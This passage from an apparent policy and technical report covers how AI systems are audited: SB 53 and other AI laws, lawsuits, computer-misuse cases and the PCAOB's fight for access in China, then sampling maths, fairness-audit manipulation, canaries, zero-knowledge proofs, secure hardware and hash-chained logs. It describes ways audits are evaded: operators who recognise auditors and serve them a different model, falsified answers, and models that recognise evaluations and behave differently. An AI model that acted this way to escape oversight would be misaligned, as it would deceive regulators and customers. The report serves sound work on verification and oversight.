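California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must also describe how they use outside evaluators, but a developer that uses none can comply by saying so.

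An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but an amendment on 2 September 2025 removed the requirement, according to *AI Audits*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lost a similar requirement during drafting. Like SB 53, it relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and it requires developers to file the reports within 72 hours.

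The Hugging Face breach, one of the year's best-known AI incidents, exposed a weakness in SB 53, California's main AI safety law. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the breach did not trigger the law's reporting duty because the law defines a critical incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, and largely leaves out what a model does during an evaluation. A mandatory audit might not have prevented the breach, but the auditor could have asked about it even though it did not meet the state's definition.

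Some legislators have tried to restore the audits. The table compares the two enacted laws with three bills.

| Measure | Outside checks | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required; developers disclose any they use | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 2027 |
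| Illinois HB 3506 | Yearly audit with access to all material reasonably necessary; report published within 90 days | Up to $1 million | Introduced in 2025 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Much the same, with auditors who have technical expertise in model safety | Up to $1 million per violation | Introduced in June 2025 |
| Federal AI Risk Management and Security Act | Safety reviews under a permanent AI Safety Board | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | Blocked in the Senate, September 2026 |

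The Illinois and Michigan bills would give auditors a legal right to see material, which neither enacted law does. Both would let developers redact the public report but require them to justify each redaction and keep a complete copy for the state's attorney general. This is a useful compromise because a developer could protect a real secret without making the final decision about whether it was one. New York City already requires independent bias audits of some hiring tools, but that law does not cover dangerous capabilities or the reliability of agents.

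Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the federal bill on 24 September 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Five days later they tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and a Republican objected. Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

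*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that separate talks between the parties had also stalled by then. The draft in those talks would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A federal deal could therefore override the states' own audit requirements. The Schatz-Warner bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, so a new version may have a better chance of passing, though the president could veto it.

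### Evidence in a lawsuit

American courts can already force an AI company to disclose a great deal. During discovery in a civil case, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. When the *New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, they asked for records of ChatGPT's responses to users. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

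No standard customer contract offers anything comparable. Discovery can also reach companies outside the dispute, because a litigant can subpoena them. If the invoice company sued C in an American court, it could seek E's records of the failed payment without a contract with E, and it could hire D as its expert to study them.

But discovery is available only after the harm, and only to someone with a plausible legal claim. The request must be relevant to that claim and proportionate to what is at stake, so a court would probably not order access to E's whole model over one misdirected payment. Judges usually keep sensitive material confidential, so D could not use what it learned to warn its other clients. A customer that has accepted an arbitration clause may never reach a court, and arbitrators allow less disclosure and have weaker powers over outsiders like E.

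### Access without an invitation

An auditor who cannot compel access might try to get in without permission. In the United States, the main law against this is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. Breaking into C's servers to copy its logs would plainly violate the CFAA. Cases are harder when an auditor uses a system open to the public or to customers in ways the operator dislikes.

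The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the CFAA covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they may lawfully obtain. The Court did not decide whether a contract or policy can put part of a system off limits, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can.

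*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* arose after LinkedIn told hiQ to stop scraping public profiles, which hiQ used to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that scraping pages anyone can view probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

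Auditors have to worry about both criminal and civil liability. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake job-seeker profiles to test whether hiring websites discriminated. A federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking a website's terms in this way would not be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The ruling is reassuring for anyone who tests a chatbot from an account the developer would not approve of, but other courts do not have to follow it, and the developer can still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

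The newest case concerns whether a user can let an AI agent into a service whose operator objects. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Before Comet's launch, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a label to the assistant's traffic that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon then sued in November 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

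Amazon won at first. On 9 March 2026 a district judge found that users' permission did not override Amazon's refusal and ordered Perplexity to stop, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) recounts. A Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to support her ruling. It held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users willingly shared their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

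The Ninth Circuit reversed the order on 4 August 2026. It held that when a user gives the agent a task, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026), so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had accessed them without authorization. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the outcome right both legally and technically.

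The ruling suggests that D could write testing software for the company to run from its own account with C. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the company would then be the one accessing C's system, and C has already agreed to let it in. But the court was ruling on a preliminary order and the evidence so far, and a tool that D ran from its own servers might look more like Power Ventures than Comet.

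The ruling also did not require Amazon to admit anyone. Amazon can still try to block the assistant by technical means, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* predicts that companies will rely more on their terms of service. Even if C did nothing to stop D's software, D would only see what any customer sees. Computer-misuse law determines whether an uninvited auditor can safely ask questions, but it does not give anyone a right to see the logs.

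### The audit dispute with China

American financial regulators were also refused access for years. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Many Chinese companies listed there, but China would not let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing its sovereignty and state secrets. The PCAOB therefore had no practical way to carry out its legal duty to inspect these firms.

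The danger of leaving auditors uninspected became obvious in 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented around $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which barred a company's shares from US trading if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut this to two years. The act put about 200 companies at risk of a trading ban, but it did not try to force Chinese audit firms to admit inspectors.

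In August 2022, China signed an agreement that let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview staff. Its inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had secured complete access for the first time. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, which nobody outside could have established while the firms were closed to inspectors.

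The United States succeeded by controlling something the companies wanted. DORA applies the same kind of pressure by making an audit clause a condition of serving European banks, and the AI Act does so by making access a condition of selling in the EU market. In each case, a regulator can penalise the refusing party's customers or clients until they push for access themselves. A government could similarly allow public agencies to buy only AI tools whose vendors accept inspection.

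The comparison is weaker in other respects. PCAOB inspectors check the work of auditors who have already examined a company's accounts, using detailed standards the profession has developed over decades. For most AI systems, there is no earlier audit to check and no agreement on what a good one would contain. A government that won the right to inspect an AI developer would still have to decide what its inspectors should look for.

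Delay is a bigger problem for overseeing AI than for overseeing auditors. Twenty years passed between the law that created the PCAOB and its first full inspections in China, and the final effort alone took nearly two. Inspectors can still use two-year-old working papers to judge whether an auditor did its job, but they can learn little from two-year-old test results about an AI model that the developer has since replaced several times.

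Five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, also chose to leave the New York Stock Exchange, announcing their withdrawal in August 2022. They could do so because they had shares listed elsewhere and the backing of the Chinese state.

### Where jurisdiction ends

AI developers can also avoid an inspection by leaving the EU market. The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world if they put a model on that market, which is why the Commission could write to companies in Asia and the United States. But a developer with no European customers, offices or assets has little reason to answer. One with European customers could withdraw and keep selling elsewhere, and the Commission would lose its leverage. Withdrawing would be very expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic, but much less so for a small vendor with only a few European clients.

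Foreign governments may resist as well. China's securities law forbids companies to give certain documents to overseas regulators without official approval, so a Chinese audit firm could be punished at home for obeying an American inspector. An AI developer could face the same conflict if its government treated model weights as a matter of national security. The 2022 agreement needed the Chinese government's consent, and an EU order to inspect weights held in California or Hangzhou might also need the consent of the government there.

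The Commission can order a developer to stop offering an open-weight model in the EU and fine it for hiding what it knew about the risks, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. An auditor can study one of those copies without the developer's permission. However, each person who runs a copy keeps their own logs, and a regulator would have to find these people before it could demand anything from them.

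## What can be proved about a system without its operator's help

An auditor with no contract and no legal power can still question any system that sells accounts to the public. How much the auditor can prove from the answers depends on the number of questions and on whether the operator treats the auditor like any other customer. If the operator gives the auditor special treatment, asking more questions may achieve nothing. Cryptography and secure hardware can solve much of this problem, but only someone who controls the machines can run these tools.

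### How many questions are enough

Suppose a system misbehaves with probability p each time someone uses it, and an auditor sends it n independent queries. Each query misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the auditor needs roughly 3/p queries.

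An auditor needs about 30,000 queries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses. With 1,000 queries, the auditor would miss it about 90 percent of the time, and with 10,000, about 37 percent of the time. Behaviour this rare can matter because a service that handles a million requests a day would show it about 100 times a day.

In the invoice example, suppose vendor C's agent sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong supplier. A company that makes 2,000 payments a month would see an error about every five months. D, the monitoring firm, would have to test 15 months' worth of invoices to have a 95 percent chance of catching an error. If the agent handled all of them correctly, D could say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate was below about one in 10,000, but not that it was zero.

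This arithmetic assumes that the test queries resemble real use and that the system under test is the one customers get. If the agent fails only on invoices in Swiss francs and D's test set has none, D will never see the fault. D can also do better than the formula by testing where it suspects faults, which raises p.

### When the operator recognises the auditor

Suppose the operator serves customers a model, f, but recognises the auditor's account and sends its queries to a better-behaved model, g. When the auditor submits queries x₁, …, xₙ, it receives g(x₁), …, g(xₙ).

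An honest operator who used g for everyone would have sent the same answers. Any test based on those answers therefore gives the honest and dishonest operators the same verdict. Increasing n does not help, because none of the answers contains any information about f. The argument still holds if the models answer partly at random, because the auditor gets each set of answers with the same probability from either operator.

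Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An operator can also mislead regulators without a second model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, without Meta having to filter them systematically.

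An auditor can respond by going undercover, using ordinary accounts and asking questions that look like a customer's. The operator then no longer knows which queries to divert, so a few hundred anonymous queries may be more informative than a million from a known address. But a regulator usually has to announce its audit, and testing some subjects reveals the auditor, since few ordinary customers send a chatbot thousands of questions about, for example, nerve agents.

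### What a company can change after an audit

Most formal work on manipulated audits concerns models that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. The usual measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the approval rates of two groups. For a model h and a group label A, it is μ(h) = P(h(x) = 1 | A = 1) − P(h(x) = 1 | A = 0). A lender that approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women has a gap of 0.10.

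*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) assumes that a company answers truthfully during the audit but may switch to another model afterwards. The new model has to give the same answers as the old one to the auditor's questions, since the auditor could ask them again. The auditor also knows which family of models, H, the company uses, such as models that add up a weighted score.

After the auditor asks a set of questions S, some models in H still match all the answers. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if its estimate of the gap stays within ε of the true gap whichever of these models the company switches to.

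Random sampling can fail this test even when it measures the original model accurately. In Yan and Zhang's example, the company's models can give any pattern of answers for one group, but every model rejects everyone in the other group. Suppose the auditor randomly samples half of the first group, say 100 of its 200 members, and gets a good estimate of the group's approval rate. The company can then change its answers for the other 100 and move the gap between the two groups' approval rates by as much as 0.5.

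Well-chosen questions help when the family of models is simple. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some income cut-off, and there are 1,000 possible cut-offs. The auditor can find the right one with ten questions by halving the range each time. Only one model then fits the answers, so the lender can't switch to another without contradicting them.

Yan and Zhang extend this idea to other families by treating the audit as a game. The auditor picks the question that minimises the number of further questions needed in the worst case, and stops when all the remaining models have gaps within 2ε of one another. The worst-case number of questions for a set of models V, written Cost(V), is 0 if the models already meet that condition, and otherwise 1 + minₓ maxᵧ Cost(V[x, y]), where V[x, y] contains the models in V that answer y to question x. They prove that this method needs at most Cost(H)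 questions, and that any deterministic method limited to fewer questions gives an estimate off by more than ε for at least one model in H. Since Cost(H) is usually too hard to compute, they also give a randomised method that needs only somewhat more questions.

The advantage of clever questions disappears with very flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a company whose models can produce any pattern of answers at all. They prove that the gaps of the models still consistent with the audit then span a range of exactly

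2 − [P(X ∈ S | A = 1) + P(X ∈ S | A = 0)].

The two probabilities are the shares of each group that the auditor asked about. If it asked about 10 percent of each, the range is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A gap can only lie between −1 and 1, so the range was 2 before the audit, and asking about a tenth of the population narrowed it by only 0.2. The formula depends on how many people the auditor picks from each group, not which ones, so no strategy can beat random sampling. The same result applies when the auditor doesn't know what family of models the company uses, which is normal with a closed commercial system.

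No real model can produce every pattern, but much the same conclusion holds if the company can find models that repeat the audited answers and elsewhere sort people by group with few errors. Godinot and colleagues also tested four types of model on three datasets, with audits that covered 10 percent of the data. Simple linear models left little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets. The most flexible models allowed manipulation across almost the full range of 2 on two datasets, but much less on the third, which concerns reoffending.

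These worst-case results show what a company could get away with, not what companies do. They also concern small classifiers, not chatbots or agents, but a large language model is far more flexible than any model in the experiments and is unlikely to be easier to audit. The theorems understate the auditor's difficulty in one respect. They assume, as does *Fairness Auditing* (2026), that the deployed model still gives the answers it gave during the audit, though it may differ anywhere else. An operator who recognises the auditor can break that rule without being caught, by repeating the old answers to the auditor and giving other users different ones.

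### False answers during the audit

Godinot's 2026 paper with Azogagh drops the assumption that the company answers truthfully. If the true gap between two groups is d, the auditor tolerates a gap of ε, and the smaller group in the audit has n_min members, the company must falsify at least (d − ε) × n_min answers, rounded up, to pass. In an audit of 400 people split equally into two groups, a company that is 0.01 over the limit needs to falsify only two answers.

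The auditor can plant canaries, questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it asked them earlier through an ordinary account. With k canaries in an audit of n questions, of which the company falsifies m, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k,

where q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a canary. With two false answers in 400 and perfectly disguised canaries, 20 of them catch the company about 10 percent of the time and 100 catch it about 39 percent of the time. If the company recognises every canary, q is zero and so is the chance of detection.

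To improve the odds of detection, Godinot and colleagues hide the real audit inside a larger one. The company might have to answer 4,000 questions and send the auditor a digest that commits it to those answers. The auditor then collects the 400 it wants by private information retrieval, which fetches records from a database without revealing which ones. Because the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will collect, it has to falsify many more of them to hide the same gap, which raises its risk of falsifying a canary.

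A company could still answer all 4,000 questions from a fairer model. But if that model differed from the real one on 10 percent of questions, 20 well-disguised canaries would expose the substitution about 88 percent of the time. They would do so because the auditor can compare the official answers with answers it got without being recognised. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) also relies on secrecy. An auditor who already knows something about the right answers can detect manipulation, as long as the company does not know exactly what the auditor knows.

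The hidden-audit method also assumes that a regulator has the authority to make the company follow the procedure. D could plant canaries on its own, but it could not make C answer 4,000 questions and commit to the answers.

Deeper access lets auditors detect some kinds of manipulation but not others. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), an auditor who can only send queries will not discover that a developer edited a model's parameters by hand, while one with the training data and code will. But a developer can also train many acceptable models and pick the one that suits it without disclosing the others. Rerunning the disclosed code on the disclosed data then reproduces the chosen model perfectly, so it doesn't reveal the selection. An auditor could check the selection method only if the developer registered it before training. In an experiment on small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues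 also found that access determined whether auditors could detect manipulation.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the model

The trick with f and g works because nothing ties the model that the auditor tests to the one that customers use. A cryptographic commitment can partly tie the two together. The developer runs the model's weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and publishes the string. Changing even one weight changes the string, and in practice nobody can recover the weights from it or find a second set of weights that produces it.

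An inspector who later sees the weights can recompute the fingerprint and check that these are the weights the developer committed to. The fingerprint alone is of little use to an auditor who never sees the weights, since a developer could publish the fingerprint of one model and keep serving another. The auditor also needs evidence that a particular answer came from the model with that fingerprint.

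### Zero-knowledge proofs

An operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case, the statement would be that the operator has weights matching a published fingerprint, and that running the model with them on a given prompt produces a given reply. To prove it, the operator rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers a random set of checks on them. If any step of the calculation is false, the checks fail with overwhelming probability. The operator can derive the random checks from a hash function, so that anyone can verify the finished proof later without further contact.

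The main obstacle has been computing time, because the operator does slow cryptography for every small step of an enormous calculation. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites an earlier figure of 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for Llama-3 8B, a fairly small model, on one processor core.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster system, FlashProve, in November. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s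 FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

| Step | Who does it | Cost with FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | Operator, once per model | About 39 minutes, which covers roughly 16 million requests |
| Prove replies | Operator | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip; 72 to 94 times the chip time of running the model normally |
| Send a proof | Operator | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
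| Check a proof | Customer or auditor | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

The headline speed comes from proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a speed of 17 tokens a second for a single request, so one full-length proof takes about a minute. FlashProve also handles no more than 1,024 tokens per request, which is less than many agents read before taking their first action.

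Proving every reply would be impractical for a large service. A million full-length requests a day would produce almost 19 terabytes of proofs, in addition to the chip time needed to make them. But FlashProve creates its proofs after the model has replied, so an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample once the replies had gone out. Proving one reply in 1,000 would take 7 to 9 percent more chip time. With random sampling, an operator who often served the wrong model would soon have to produce a proof that it could not make.

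Such a scheme would defeat the trick with f and g if the developer published one fingerprint for everyone. An evaluator could test the model with that fingerprint, and customers could check that they were getting the same model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports considerable interest in this use and describes it as feasible with current methods. The same proofs could expose a dishonest middleman. If C told the company that its agent ran on E's best model, E's proofs could confirm the claim, but only if C passed them on.

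A valid proof identifies the model that produced a reply but does not show that the model is safe or that the reply is correct. It also does not cover the filters and other software around the model. A model that has learned to recognise evaluations can behave differently under test, even if the developer uses the same weights in testing and deployment. The developer may not know this is happening.

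FlashProve is also a prototype. The team proved its security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. In early November, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory had plans to deploy the system, according to Сизов's *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (2026).

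Other methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator commits to a record of the model's whole calculation and then reveals a few randomly chosen parts of it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but a spot check can miss a small deviation. In *TOPLOC*, whoever runs the model saves small fingerprints of its internal calculations, which other providers can check with a fraction of the original computation. The checker needs a copy of the model, so this method suits open-weight models.

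Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover a system's behaviour towards real users. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a scheme in which the operator commits to its model and the checker holds a fingerprint of each question and answer from real use. The operator later proves, without revealing the answers, that it counted each group's approvals correctly and that the gap between groups is below an agreed limit. Using a special model for auditors would not help the operator, because the proof covers the decisions that customers received.

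### Secure hardware

Hardware attestation takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because it identifies the software that was loaded instead of proving each calculation. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software being loaded. An auditor sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old signature.

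Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related arrangement, in which only servers proven trustworthy can read a user's encrypted data. This addresses another weakness, which is that an operator could attest one trustworthy machine and send customers' requests to another. Customers can guard against this by encrypting their requests so that only the attested machine can read them.

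The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and know which program the expected fingerprint identifies. If C's chip reports a fingerprint that D has never seen, D learns only that some unknown program is running. C has to show D the program or have someone D trusts examine it. Physical tampering is another problem, and noze points out that the protection Nvidia declares for its H100 does not cover physical attacks. A bank that rents a server may worry little about this, since its main concern is other people's software. An auditor who distrusts the operator has more reason to worry, because the operator may own the building and have sole access to the machine.

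### Logs that reveal later changes

When C's agent pays the wrong supplier, D mostly wants to know what the agent did, and a proof of which model it used won't show that. D needs C's log and some assurance that C has not rewritten it. A hash chain can provide that assurance. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ), where H is a hash function.

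In a toy version, each entry has a number and the starting fingerprint is zero. Each new fingerprint is the last two digits of the sum of the entry's number and 17 times the previous fingerprint. Real systems use much stronger functions, such as SHA-256. Suppose invoice 12 came from supplier 45, but the agent paid supplier 30. C later changes the third entry so that the agent appears to have chosen the right supplier.

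| Log entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened invoice 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Looked up supplier 45 | 45 | 49 | 49 |
| 3. Chose supplier 30 as payee (edited to 45) | 30 (edited to 45) | 63 | 78 |
| 4. Sent payment 8 for approval | 8 | 79 | 34 |

If C sent D the final fingerprint, 79, on the day of the payment, D can recalculate the chain from the edited log, get 34, and know that someone has changed the log. Deleting or reordering entries would also change the final fingerprint. But D must have received 79 before the edit. Otherwise, C can recalculate the chain and present 34 as the original.

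Now suppose that between the second and third steps the agent read a forged email claiming that supplier 30 had taken over supplier 45. C's software does not log emails, so the log has the same four entries, the fingerprints are still 12, 49, 63 and 79, and D's check succeeds. The email fully explains the wrong payment, but D cannot detect it from the chain, because a hash chain protects only what the software writes down. D might find a trace of the email in someone else's records, such as those of the company's mail server, if their formats allow D to match them to the payment.

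### What these tools change about refusal

All of these tools require the operator to publish the fingerprint, run the prover, start the attested software or keep the log. An outsider cannot do any of this for a system it does not control. If C declines, D can only query the system, within the limits described above.

These tools weaken secrecy as a reason for refusing access. A developer who says it cannot identify the model behind a reply without exposing its weights now has to explain why FlashProve or a similar tool wouldn't work, though it can still fairly object to the cost. Similar methods can protect against copying. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes that an auditor submit one person from each group and see only how the model's treatment of them compares, not its individual predictions. The auditor can then assess fairness while learning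 much less about how to rebuild the model.

Some operators may want to take part. The AViD workshop notes that developers could use verifiable inference to detect tampering by insiders, and that companies hosting open-weight models could use it to show customers they aren't substituting a smaller model to save money. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) gives such substitution as a reason customers need these checks. If enough operators offered proofs, a refusal would look more suspicious than it does now.

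Developers still have a stronger case for secrecy when a question cannot be stated as a calculation. An operator can prove something about the gap between two approval rates without revealing the data, because the gap can be calculated with a formula. There is no such formula for why an agent believed an email, so someone has to read the logs and perhaps the model's reasoning, the material that developers most want to protect.

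### Chip makers and cloud hosts

If the operator won't run these tools, a law could in principle require someone else to. Most developers buy their chips from a handful of companies, and many rent servers from a large cloud provider. A government could require chipmakers to build chips that report what they are running, or require cloud providers to keep records that the developer cannot alter. The operator's consent would then matter less, because it could not run its system without hardware.

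Proof without the operator's help would work best for fairly coarse facts. A cloud host knows how many chips a customer rents, how much power they use and how much data moves between them. It could probably use this to tell whether the customer was training a large new model or answering users' questions, which would help to enforce a limit on training. Razzaq lists a related use for FlashProve, in which regulators confirm that hardware is serving an existing model.

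A host would be much less help to D. It could confirm that C's server was running at the time of the payment and contacted E's, but not which supplier record the agent read. Encrypted connections hide the content, and secure hardware hides even more because it is designed to stop the host from looking inside. To have hosts monitor their customers, a government would have to weaken the protection that makes companies willing to put weights and private data on rented machines. Even a chip that reported its software accurately would give D only a fingerprint, and C would still have to explain what the fingerprint stood for.

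The largest developers could also avoid a rule that covered only outside hosts. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it is the developer, operator, host and chip designer for its own models. A rule for chip makers would not affect the many chips already in use that lack the necessary features, and it would bind only manufacturers the government can regulate.

Compelling the host therefore changes who has to cooperate. Whoever controls the server can reveal some facts about it against the developer's wishes, and a state may find it easier to pressure three cloud companies than hundreds of AI vendors. But the host, like the developer, must be willing or under a legal order, and D has no more power over C's host than over C.

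## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

When an operator answers honestly, an auditor learns something from every reply, so one with only black-box access can sometimes compensate by asking more questions. Researchers have begun to measure how well this works by giving auditors different amounts of access to models whose faults the researchers already know, then counting how often the auditors get the right answer. The value of deeper access depends heavily on what the auditor is trying to find out.

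### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources in November 2026: how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. The auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, which they trained on examples with known answers and tested on new ones. They varied its computing power by giving it between about 500 and 200,000 adjustable numbers.

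At the lowest level of access, the probe got only the model's final answer. The next level added the model's confidence in that answer. Further levels added hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues ran every combination of the three resources 64 times with different random choices. An auditor could make up for limited access with more queries if that gave as good an audit as more access and fewer queries.

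They measured success on two of their three tasks by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". In lie detection, this is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. If a probe scores three lies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest replies at 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

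### Questions that more queries can answer

The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and used the probe to put between 4 and 100 questions to each one. For reasonably large probes, more questions cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

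Basic statistics explains most of this. If an auditor questions n₁ people from one group and n₀ from the other, and the model approves shares p₁ and p₀ of them, the standard error of the estimated gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀).

With approval rates near 50 percent, 100 questions split equally between the groups give a standard error of 0.10 for the gap in approval rates, and 10,000 questions give 0.01. The gap depends only on the model's answers, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need for access to the hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues' charts show only the run with the best test score out of 64, so an auditor with one attempt should expect somewhat larger errors.

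Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested query-only audits on models closer to a commercial product. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict patients' death or dependency. They made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as underestimating the risk for some patients or reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times through a tool that returned only the model's numerical predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and missed the smallest of the reversals in the other three. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

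Access to the weights barely improved GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of neural networks, though Liu and Yang tested this on only two networks, neither with planted flaws. The descriptions accounted for 95.1 percent of the variation in the networks' predictions when GPT-6 Astra had the weights and 94.7 percent when it did not.

False alarms were a bigger problem. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60 percent of those failed a test set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small features of the models, but 15 percent of the 1,089 described something they could not find in the model. The prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment does not show what GPT-6 Astra would find without that hint. Still, a hospital could use the same method on a vendor's model and check each reported problem with further queries, without the vendor's help.

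A black-box audit can ask many questions and still miss bias if they are the wrong ones. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an audit that alters a language model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept, such as a person's gender, and checks whether the model's decision changes. This often revealed substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test showed little. A differently designed black-box test then confirmed the bias. White-box access therefore helped mainly by showing where to look, and an outsider asking better questions could have found the bias without it.

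### A question that queries cannot answer

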